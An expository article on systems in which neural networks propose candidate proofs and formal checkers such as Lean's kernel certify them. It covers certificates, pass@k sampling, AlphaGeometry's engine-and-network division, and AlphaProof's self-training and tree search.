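# Systems in which neural networks propose and formal checkers certify

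## What a generate-and-verify system is

A generate-and-verify system is a computer system with two parts. The proposer produces candidate answers, such as proofs, programs or single steps toward them. The checker accepts or rejects each candidate by fixed rules, regardless of the candidate's source. In recent systems the proposer is a neural network, often a large language model like those behind chatbots, and the checker is a conventional program that people wrote and can read. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to solve olympiad mathematics problems, work this way. So do general-purpose language models when they write proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

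Separating proposing from checking matters most when candidates are too long for people to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had translated from the existing mathematics in 11 days. Hardly anyone will read that proof, but mathematicians can rely on it if the checker works and the formal statement matches the theorem.

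### Why the network is opaque

A neural network is a long calculation. Software turns the input, such as the text of a theorem, into lists of numbers. The network multiplies and adds these with a fixed set of other numbers, its parameters, and the software turns the final list back into text. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, and a training procedure, rather than a person, sets their values. The procedure starts with random values and adjusts them little by little, over a vast number of examples, to improve the outputs.

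An engineer with access to the model can print every parameter and intermediate result, but the printout contains no line such as "try induction when the statement concerns all whole numbers". Researchers can explain some parts of some networks, but nobody can follow a large model's whole computation the way a programmer follows hand-written code. So nobody can inspect the network and conclude that its next proof will be correct. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because the explanation comes from the same network.

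### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians writing for each other skip steps that a trained reader can supply, but a formal proof includes every step. *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon's history of early proof software, gives the conventional definition of a formal proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. For example, one rule allows a proof that contains "P" and "if P then Q" to continue with "Q". A program can check that step by comparing strings of symbols. A proof may take years to find, but it is finite, and a program can check all of it without any mathematical insight.

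A proof assistant is software in which people, or other programs, write statements and proofs of this kind. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are well-known examples. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular of them among mathematicians. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, a programmer's introduction to the language, begins with about the smallest theorem there is:

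```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The statement, 2 = 2, stands after the colon, and the proof comes after the word `by`. Here the proof is a single command, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. The same command fails on a false statement:

```lean
theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := by
  rfl
```

Lean reports an error, because the two sides do not match and `rfl` has no proof to build.

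Commands like `rfl` are called tactics, which are programs that try to construct proofs, sometimes through long and complicated searches. Users do not have to trust tactics because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a tactic must produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language, and the kernel, a small program at the core of the proof assistant, then checks that proof. A buggy tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one. Lean was therefore a generate-and-verify system before anyone attached a neural network to it, and a language model that writes Lean is another proposer.

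The kernel checks a proof relative to the axioms in force. Abramov declares 2 = 3 as a new axiom, and Lean then accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 6. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal, true or false, so that an author can leave a gap and fill it later. Lean can print the list of axioms behind a theorem. The list includes any added axiom the proof relies on, and a leftover `sorry` also appears there as an axiom. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, only three standard axioms of Lean's logic should appear in the list.

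Most proofs draw on Mathlib rather than starting directly from the axioms. Mathlib is a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017 and that human reviewers oversee. By Hales's count, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library in one line, which saves work for neural networks as well as people.

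### Certificates and soundness

An answer can be much harder to find than to check. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest, around 1960, that gave entrants five minutes to factor 8051. Trying one prime after another succeeds on the twenty-third, 83. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Pomerance spent too long looking for the trick and missed the problem. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

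A certificate is an object that shows a claim to be true and that a checker can verify. For example, the pair 83 and 97 is a certificate that 8051 is not prime. The checker multiplies the two numbers and compares the product with 8051. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and this one is sound because no prime is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Lean can also check that 83 × 97 = 8051. It accepts the one-word proof `rfl` after computing the left side and comparing it with the right.

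A sound checker can still reject a certificate offered for a true claim. If someone submits 81 and 99 as factors of 8051, the checker rejects them because their product is 8019, but 8051 is still not prime. A rejection shows only that the certificate is invalid and leaves the claim open. A valid certificate, in turn, proves only its own claim. The factors 83 and 97 prove that 8051 is not prime, but proving that 83 and 97 are themselves prime takes a few more divisions (by 2, 3, 5 and 7).

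The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as numbers grow. In the 1970s Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* carried an estimate that a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. Pomerance's quadratic sieve factored it in 1994, and checking the result still took one multiplication. Pomerance concludes that people who factor large numbers can manage well with a procedure nobody has proved to work, since anyone can check the factors it produces. Neural networks are also procedures that nobody has proved to work, so the same reasoning applies to them when their output can be checked.

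### The idea before neural networks

Proof checking by computer goes back to Automath, a formal language with its own proof checker that the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. The strict separation of search from checking owes most to Robin Milner. In 1972, at Stanford, Milner developed LCF, a proof checker for the Logic for Computable Functions. It stored every proof in full, so the computer's memory limited how long a proof could be. For a successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard their proofs to save memory.

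Once proofs were no longer stored, the system needed another way to stop a careless program from declaring any formula a theorem. Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. Only a few functions, which implement the axioms and rules of inference, can produce values of that type. He and two assistants designed the programming language ML to enforce this restriction. Users could then write search programs of any complexity, since even a badly faulty one could not produce a false theorem. *Publications on LCF and HOL* claims only a great reduction in the possibility of soundness errors, and programmers still occasionally find bugs in kernels.

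Lean and Rocq keep the separation, but their tactics write the proof out as an object that the kernel checks afterwards. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* contrasts this design with Milner's. Because the written proof remains available, a second kernel by different programmers can check it again.

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to untrusted software, which an operating system's kernel (its central program, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) sometimes has to run. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, they had the operating system publish a safety policy and required each program to come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. They called this proof-carrying code. The system checks the proof, which is quick, and then runs the program at full speed. A digital signature would only establish who wrote the code, and Necula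 points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that trusted people make mistakes too. He also notes that if someone tampers with the code or its proof in transit, the two usually no longer match and the check fails. If the check still succeeds, the proof shows that the altered code is safe.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to a similar view from ordinary programming, after a bug turned up in their software library's test for whether a graph can be drawn flat without crossing edges. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that delivers, with each output, an easily checked proof that the output is correct. In the paper's first example, the task is to decide whether the points of a graph can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust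 it. A certifying program supports a yes with the colouring itself and a no with a closed loop of odd length, which makes such a colouring impossible. Users need to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but not how the program found the loop or why one always exists when the answer is no.

In these older systems, a correct certifying algorithm always produces a valid certificate, so a rejection means that something has broken. A neural network has no such guarantee, and rejections are normal.

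### Why a weak proposer can still be useful

With a sound checker behind it, a proposer can afford to be wrong most of the time. Suppose that each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of producing a valid proof, the chance that all k = 256 attempts fail is 0.99^256, or about 7.6%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 92%. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so the user never sees them. A proposer with p = 0.1% needs about ten times as many attempts, roughly 2,570, for the same chance of success.

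Researchers call this quantity pass@k. Plugging an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, so they usually generate N attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts drawn from the N include at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), for instance, uses N = 256 and values of k from 1 to 256.

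In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 times per problem. On Lean proofs and contest programming, it overtook the single-attempt score of GPT-4o, then a far stronger model. Their results also show that the formula overestimates success when it is given an average. Gemma-2B, a smaller model still, solved 0.02% of programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had offered the same 0.02% chance, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. The model had a reasonable chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest, so repetition helped much less than the average suggested.

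Stronger models show the same pattern. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, the best configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18.8% of the problems in one run and 23.6% in at least one of five runs. If every problem had an independent 18.8% chance of being solved in each run, five runs would have solved about 65%.

Attempts may also lack independence because a model that receives the same prompt repeatedly, with little randomness in its settings, can produce near-copies of one idea. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb, which it acknowledges is crude: if the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then k attempts are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. By this estimate, 256 attempts with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. At a success rate of p = 1% per attempt, the chance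 of finding a proof drops from 92% to about 9%.

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, found this problem in an older open model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. On a standard set of 244 theorems, it proved 38 with 16 attempts each, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64. Burton then made the attempts start differently, using a fixed list of 15 openings such as "simplify" or "split the goal", and the count rose to 55 with 16 attempts and 60 with 64. Rewording the instructions instead gave 38 again, and adding irrelevant comments cut the count to 25, so variety alone was not enough. Nearly all the gains from the openings were on theorems that other provers had already solved, and none were among the 117 that no other prover in the comparison had solved. Burton attributes the lack of variety in the model's attempts to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training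 that also gave the model its ability to prove theorems.

Dependence between attempts can also help. If the model sees why its last attempt failed, its next one may be better than a fresh start. The *TCSAlgBench* comparisons suggest that, for a fixed number of attempts, revising this way often works better than starting over.

### How formal checking differs from tests and from a second network

This approach needs a reliable way to pick out the one good candidate among hundreds of bad ones. Programmers mostly use tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. Tests take little effort and catch many errors, but they cover only the inputs that someone tried. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a test suite of those 40 cases would not expose the error in the claim that it always gives a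 prime. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A sound proof checker would never accept the general claim, since no valid proof of it exists. McConnell and colleagues cite the flaw in Intel's Pentium processor as a real bug that got past testing.

Another option is to have a second neural network judge each candidate. This network is also opaque, and it may share the proposer's blind spots. Generating more candidates raises the chance of finding a correct one, but it also raises the chance that the judge approves a bad one. A judge that wrongly approves 1% of bad candidates has about a 92% chance of approving at least one of 256 independent bad candidates.

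Brown and colleagues tested networks on math word problems, for which they had no formal checker. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers, they often missed the correct one, and the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Networks have become much better at judging answers since 2024, so the size of that gap is out of date.

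Neural judges can do some checks that a kernel cannot. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) backs all 64 of its numbered mathematical statements with Lean proofs that the kernel accepts. Separately, AI systems compared the formal statements with the paper's definitions, hypotheses and conclusions. The kernel establishes that the proofs prove the formal statements, but it cannot check whether those statements match what the authors meant. An AI audit gives evidence that they match, but no guarantee.

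### The argument for verifiable results from uninterpreted networks

These pieces combine into an argument that one can use such networks safely, for some purposes, without understanding them. It has four premises:

- People can state the goal exactly, as a theorem or as a precise description (a specification) of what a program must do.
- The checker accepts only candidates that meet that statement.
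- Networks find certificates often enough, and cheaply enough, to be worth running.
- The guarantee on an accepted result does not depend on the network that produced it.

The conclusion is that verifiable results can compete with the unchecked output of ordinary deep learning while the network itself stays uninterpreted.

The oldest of these claims is that the guarantee does not depend on the network. Mehlhorn's lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* note that users need to understand the checker and what a certificate proves, but that the main program could even be kept secret. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, so that the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The independence follows almost directly from the design, because the checker receives only a statement and a candidate. The exception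 is that the candidate is itself code that the checking software has to process, and a hostile candidate might attack that software. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them.

People can state some goals exactly, such as proving that 8051 is not prime or proving Fermat's Last Theorem. "Translate this poem well" is not an exact goal, so no amount of computing will produce a certificate for it. Even an exact statement may not express the goal people had in mind.

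The premise about frequency and cost is empirical, and whether it holds changes as models improve. It can fail even when everything else is in place. From the 1970s until 1994, people trying to factor that 129-digit number had an exact goal and a perfect checker but could not find the factors. The cost includes failed attempts, checking, and writing the specification, as well as the successful attempt. A network that simply answers does not have these additional costs.

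An interpretable model, one whose computation a person can follow, would offer a different kind of assurance, about the model itself and so perhaps about answers that no checker covers. This is compatible with the argument, which is only that a result with a valid certificate does not need this assurance.

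## How the work is divided in AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry proves plane geometry theorems up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts. A conventional program, the symbolic engine, derives facts by fixed rules. When the engine can derive nothing more, a neural network suggests points to add to the diagram. The engine writes every deduction in the finished proof, so researchers can replace or remove the network and count how many problems the system still solves.

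### How the engine and the network take turns

The engine starts from the facts in the problem. Its deductive database applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to every set of points that fits them. One rule is that two triangles with equal sides have equal angles. Its algebraic part turns equalities between angles, lengths or ratios into linear equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c. The database and the algebra pass new facts to each other until neither finds any more, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The resulting set of facts is called the deductive closure.

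If the closure contains the goal, the proof is complete and the network isn't needed. If it doesn't, running the engine for longer won't help, since it has already derived everything its rules allow about those points. Adding an auxiliary point, one that the problem doesn't mention, may help.

The equal base angles of an isosceles triangle make a small example. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, write the theorem in the system's own language. The premises are that ABC is a triangle and that AB = AC. The goal is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. In the illustration that Trinh and colleagues give, the engine cannot get from AB = AC to the goal. The network reads the statement and proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC. The engine now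 has two new facts, that BD = DC and that D lies on BC, and it finishes in two steps:

1. Triangles ABD and ACD have AB = AC, BD = CD and the side AD in common, so the angles ABD and ACD are equal.
2. D lies on BC, so these are the angles ABC and ACB, the base angles.

Every side of a triangle has a midpoint, so anything the engine proves about A, B and C using the midpoint D is also true without D. The network therefore cannot make the theorem false by proposing D. Proposing a point that doesn't help the proof only adds to the search time.

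Harder problems need several added points. Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO took three. Each new point allows further midpoints, perpendiculars and intersections, so the possible additions are endless. AlphaGeometry therefore keeps up to 512 partial lists of constructions, uses the network to generate 32 continuations of each, runs the engine on the results, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It runs the engine at most about 262,000 times per problem. Trinh and colleagues used four graphics processors per problem for the network and 10,000 ordinary processors, shared among all the problems, for the engine. The network is small, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 words and symbols.

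### Training theorems without human proofs

To learn which points help, a network needs examples of proofs that add points. People had written very few geometry proofs in a computer-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to generate examples. A program builds a random diagram, one construction at a time, and the engine computes its closure. Each fact in the closure is a theorem about the diagram, and a traceback procedure works backwards from it to find the smallest set of premises and steps needed to prove it.

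The program then looks for points that the proof uses but that aren't needed to state the theorem. In the paper's example, the conclusion is that HA is perpendicular to BC. The theorem can be stated with only the points A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E. The program moves the construction of D and E out of the premises and into the proof. The result is a problem whose solution begins by adding two points, which is the step the network has to learn.

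The team ran this on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and, after removing duplicates, had 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of them involved an auxiliary point. The longest proof had 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of an olympiad problem. None of the olympiad problems in the test were among the generated theorems.

A network trained first on all 100 million proofs and then on the 9 million solved 25 of the 30 test problems, while one trained only on the 9 million solved 21. The broader training helped even though AlphaGeometry uses only the network's constructions and discards any deductions it writes. Trinh and colleagues explain that a good choice of point depends on what this particular engine can do with it, so training on many of the engine's own proofs helps.

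### Scores on thirty olympiad problems

The test, IMO-AG-30, consists of 30 geometry problems from IMO contests since 2000 that fit AlphaGeometry's language. AlphaGeometry solved 25, and the best earlier program in the comparison solved 10. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved none when it wrote its proofs in English. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, the average scores of human medallists on the same problems are 19.3 for bronze, 22.9 for silver and 25.9 for gold. The human scores include partial credit, so 4 points out of 7 count as 0.57 of a problem, while a program gets credit only for a complete solution. A coach of the US olympiad team graded AlphaGeometry's solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems and recommended full marks.

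One of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that step 9 of the proof for Problem 1 of the 2020 contest assumes that three points lie on a line, which the earlier steps don't establish. The mistake is in a deduction, so it comes from the symbolic engine, not the neural network.

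*Newclid* (2024), which presents a replacement for AlphaGeometry's software, attributes other weaknesses to the engine. The engine uses some unlisted rules and takes some facts from a numerical drawing. In Problem 2 of the 2009 contest, a point lies where two circles cross. Circles usually cross twice, and the program picks one crossing at random without recording which. With the other crossing, one of the written steps is false under any formal definition of angles.

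These flaws weaken the premise that the checker accepts only proofs that establish the statement. AlphaGeometry's engine both generates the deductions and checks them, whereas Lean uses a separate kernel to check proofs. Because AlphaGeometry writes out its proofs in full, other people could find the errors.

### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

AlphaGeometry 2 has a broader language, a faster engine, larger networks and a different search. The original language covered 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues raised the share to 88% by adding linear equations between angles or distances, problems whose answer is a value, and statements about moving points. Proofs also explicitly include facts taken from the drawing, such as that the vertices of two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise.

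The new engine averages 3.4 seconds on 25 problems that need auxiliary points, compared with about 1,180 for the old one. It can also handle two names for the same point, which allows a common trick. Suppose lines a and b cross at X and the goal is to show that X lies on a circle. If that is hard to prove directly, the network can instead propose X′, a point where line a meets the circle. Two different lines cross only once, so if the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X′ is X and X lies on the circle.

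The new networks build on Google's Gemini models and were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. The first network received only the problem. The new ones also receive the facts that the engine has proved, the further facts it could prove if the goal were true, and the facts that merely hold in the drawing. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove about the original points.

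AlphaGeometry 2 solves all 30 problems of the original test. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* reports the same score for TongGeometry when fine-tuned language models guide its search. On a longer list of 50 statements covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 solves 42, compared with 27 for the original system and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. It also solved 20 of 30 hard problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that never appeared there. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that it solved that year's geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. In 2025 it took 20 seconds, starting from the English text.

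### How much the network contributes

The simplest way to measure the network's share of the work is to run the engine without it. AlphaGeometry's engine alone solves 14 of the 30 problems, so the network appears to add 11. AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone solves 16 of the 50 statements, so its networks appear to add 26. But this only compares the network's points with having no points, and one could also choose points some other way or use a method that needs none.

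Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, needs none. It gives the points coordinates, turns the premises and the goal into polynomial equations, and checks by algebra whether the goal follows. For the isosceles triangle, let B = (0, 0), C = (c, 0) and A = (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes c(2x − c) = 0. The base angles are equal when the slopes of BA and CA are opposite, which becomes y(2x − c) = 0. Multiplying the goal's polynomial by c gives the same result as multiplying the premise's by y:

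c · y(2x − c) = y · c(2x − c).

The premise makes the right side zero, so the left side is zero too. The goal follows if c is not 0, meaning B and C are different points. The identity is a certificate because anyone can check it by multiplying it out, but it does little to explain why the theorem is true.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, even though they could not translate four of the problems. Fourteen of the 15 took under five seconds each on a laptop, and the other took three minutes. Wu's method combined with AlphaGeometry's engine, without the neural network, solved 21, well above the average contestant's 15.2. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's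 method together solved 27.

HAGeo, a system by Duan and colleagues, also adds auxiliary points but chooses them without a neural network. Its engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and accepts two names for one point. HAGeo calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and prefers points that have some unexpected property, such as a place where three lines meet or a midpoint that falls on a circle. It then runs the engine with a random selection of such points, up to 4,096 times per problem. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems in at most an hour and a half on a 64-core machine, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs by hand. When the team added points at random instead of using these heuristics, the system still solved 25.

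Training a network can also take much less data than it did in 2024. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a new engine, Euclidea, and paired it with a language model trained on only 100,000 synthetic problems. The system solved 22 problems, more than the same engine solved when commercial general-purpose models suggested the points.

| Engine | Source of auxiliary points | Solved, of 30 | Reported by |
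|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | none | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | GPT-4 | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | older hand-written heuristics | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry, with Wu's method | none | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | trained network | 25 (one proof wrong) | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | none | 15 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
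| AlphaGeometry 2 | several trained networks | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| HAGeo | none | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | random choice | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | new hand-written heuristics | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| Euclidea | network trained on 100,000 problems | 22 | Li and colleagues |

Engines of this kind solve about half the problems without auxiliary points, and adding points accounts for most of the rest. The points don't have to come from a network. Choosing at random is about the weakest way to propose points, yet random points with HAGeo's fast engine matched AlphaGeometry's network on this test. They also did better than hand-written heuristics with AlphaGeometry's slow engine, which suggests that much of the gain since 2024 comes from the engine. The computing budgets differed, so the table doesn't show exactly how much.

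The 30 problems are fairly easy by olympiad standards, and the choice of points matters more on harder ones. Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. With 2,048 attempts each, random points solved 204 and the heuristics 263, while AlphaGeometry solved 177. Among the 71 problems rated from 4 up to 5, random points and AlphaGeometry each solved 13 and the heuristics solved 29. Random points and AlphaGeometry solved none of the 22 problems rated 6 or more, and the heuristics solved two after 8,192 attempts.

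The comparison puts neural networks in general at a disadvantage, because it used the small network from 2024 and a beam of 16 partial lists instead of 512. Duan and colleagues did not run AlphaGeometry 2 on their problems. Chervonyi and colleagues list no run of their new engine with random points, so these results don't show how many of its 26 extra statements would also have been solved by a method of choosing points that takes less compute.

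AlphaGeometry 2's networks also depend on search. Of the 26 problems in its test that need auxiliary points, a network's single most likely suggestion solved only 2, and 32 varied suggestions without a search tree solved 9. The engine rejects a suggestion by failing to reach the goal with it. On ordinary olympiad problems, success depends mostly on the engine and the number of attempts, and a network is one of several adequate ways to choose points. There isn't yet a fair comparison of these methods on the hardest problems.

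### Why geometry suits this division

AlphaGeometry's original language has nine basic relations, such as equal lengths, parallel lines and points on the same circle. Each problem consists of points, relations between them and a goal. Once people have checked that the engine's rules are correct for those relations, they have no new definitions to check for each new theorem. In most of mathematics, a proof may rest on many definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

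The drawback is that the system handles only a narrow range of problems. Even AlphaGeometry 2 cannot express problems about inequalities, solid geometry or an arbitrary number of points. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that AlphaGeometry's language also cannot express statements that merely assert that some object exists, which more advanced mathematics uses constantly.

When Google DeepMind developed AlphaProof, its system for proving theorems in the general language Lean, Lean's library Mathlib lacked so much olympiad geometry, including incircles, that many questions were impractical even to state. The team left pure geometry to AlphaGeometry 2, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Lean has since become somewhat more practical for geometry. *MechGeo* (2026) describes an AI agent that states geometry problems in Lean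 and breaks their proofs into small algebraic goals. For Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO, it replaced one system of 16 equations in 22 variables with eight systems of at most 10 variables each. The agent has produced Lean proofs for 43 past IMO problems, though experts first had to repair 14 of the formal statements, and for Problem 2 of the 2026 contest.

People also have to check translations into AlphaGeometry's narrow language. Chervonyi and colleagues found that Gemini translated 33 of 44 IMO problems correctly. But in plane geometry, a computer can draw the diagram and measure whether the goal holds, which exposes many bad translations before anyone looks for a proof.

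The engine can also list everything its rules imply about a diagram within seconds. For geometric statements about equalities, Wu's method can in theory determine whether they are true. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all statements about whole numbers.

Trinh and colleagues write that applying their method to another field would require a computer implementation of that field's objects and definitions, a way to sample random premises, an engine that derives consequences from them, and a traceback procedure. Geometry already had decades of work on such engines. Combinatorics, their example of a harder case, had few formal definitions to sample from.

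## How a checker trains a prover: AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaGeometry learned from theorems that its own engine had generated. Lean has no engine that derives everything that follows from a set of premises, so a network that writes Lean proofs needs another source of examples. Google DeepMind extracted about 300,000 single proof steps from Mathlib to train AlphaProof, which is little data for a large network. But Lean can check a proof from any source, so a network that is still learning can attempt many proofs and train on the ones that Lean accepts.

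### Early language-model provers

GPT-f was an early prover built on a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained it on the library of Metamath, a proof language older than Lean, and it set a new record for Metamath. Training the network on general text first helped, as did training a value function, which estimates how promising an unfinished proof is, over several rounds.

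Two years later, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, trained a network on its own successes in Lean. In this method, called expert iteration, the network attempts a set of theorems, the proofs Lean accepts are added to its training data, and the retrained network tries again. With the same total amount of computation, it proved more theorems than a network that used all of it for search.

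Expert iteration needs statements of the right difficulty, because the network gets no new data from statements it can't prove and learns little from those it proves easily. Polu, Han and colleagues therefore generated inequalities of graded difficulty and collected other statements by hand. They tested the trained network on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, mostly from school contests, split evenly into development and test sets. The network proved 36.6% of the test set.

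### Eighty million statements to practise on

AlphaProof applies the same idea on a much larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the system. Its design follows AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Unlike games of chess, which all start from the same position, each theorem is a new starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge stock of statements to practise on.

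The team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them, and Gemini used these to write further examples. The translator then practised on problems for which people had already supplied a correct Lean statement. AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one, and the team added the successful translations to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Lean's checks therefore helped to train the translator too, but only on these problems.

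The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, writing many versions of each problem to raise the chance that at least one was right. In a test before the 2024 olympiad, Lean experts judged that it translated 60% of 50 olympiad problems correctly in one try. It got 81% of the algebra problems right but only 33% of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

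A wrong translation is still useful for training. If a translation leaves out the condition that n is positive, and the statement is false at n = 0, AlphaProof can practise by disproving it. On each attempt in the main training run, AlphaProof was equally likely to try to prove the statement or to disprove it.

### Searching for a proof

Lean displays an unfinished proof as text that lists the available facts and the remaining goals. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network reads this text and outputs a policy, which is a list of tactics to try next, and a value, which is an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

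Hubert and colleagues show `let p := minFac (n! + 1)` as one tactic for proving that for every whole number n there is a prime at least as large as n. It defines p as the smallest factor, other than 1, of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Once a further tactic offers p as the required prime, two goals remain: p is prime, and p is at least n. The first is easy, because the smallest such factor of a number is always prime. For the second, if p were smaller than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore 1, which is impossible.

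AlphaProof looks for such sequences by building a tree, in which each node is a state of the proof and each branch is a tactic. In every round, it follows branches down from the theorem to a state it hasn't explored. The network suggests six tactics there, and Lean runs them. AlphaProof discards those that fail, adds the others to the tree, and passes the network's estimate of the difficulty back up the path. On the way down, it picks at each state s the tactic a with the highest value of

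Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is higher when the tactic seems to lead to a short proof. If the search expects the proof to need T more tactics, Q is 0.99^(T − 1), which is 1 for T = 1, about 0.91 for T = 10 and about 0.37 for T = 100. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the tactic. The rest of the formula favours tactics that have been tried less often, and c(s) sets the strength of that preference. π is the policy's probability for the tactic, and τ reduces its influence. The paper's supplement sets τ to 200, so a tactic with a probability of 1% gets a factor of 0.977 and one with 50% gets 0.997. The policy therefore affects the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree.

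Unlike a chess program, AlphaProof has no opponent and does not have to commit to a move. It can return to any earlier state, so it keeps searching one tree until it finds a proof or a disproof, or uses up its budget.

### Scoring a step that splits the goal

AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic, so a shorter proof scores higher. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts that all need proofs, Hubert and colleagues score the state by its longest branch rather than by the total number of tactics. If proving that p is prime takes two tactics and proving that p is at least n takes six, the state scores −6 rather than −8.

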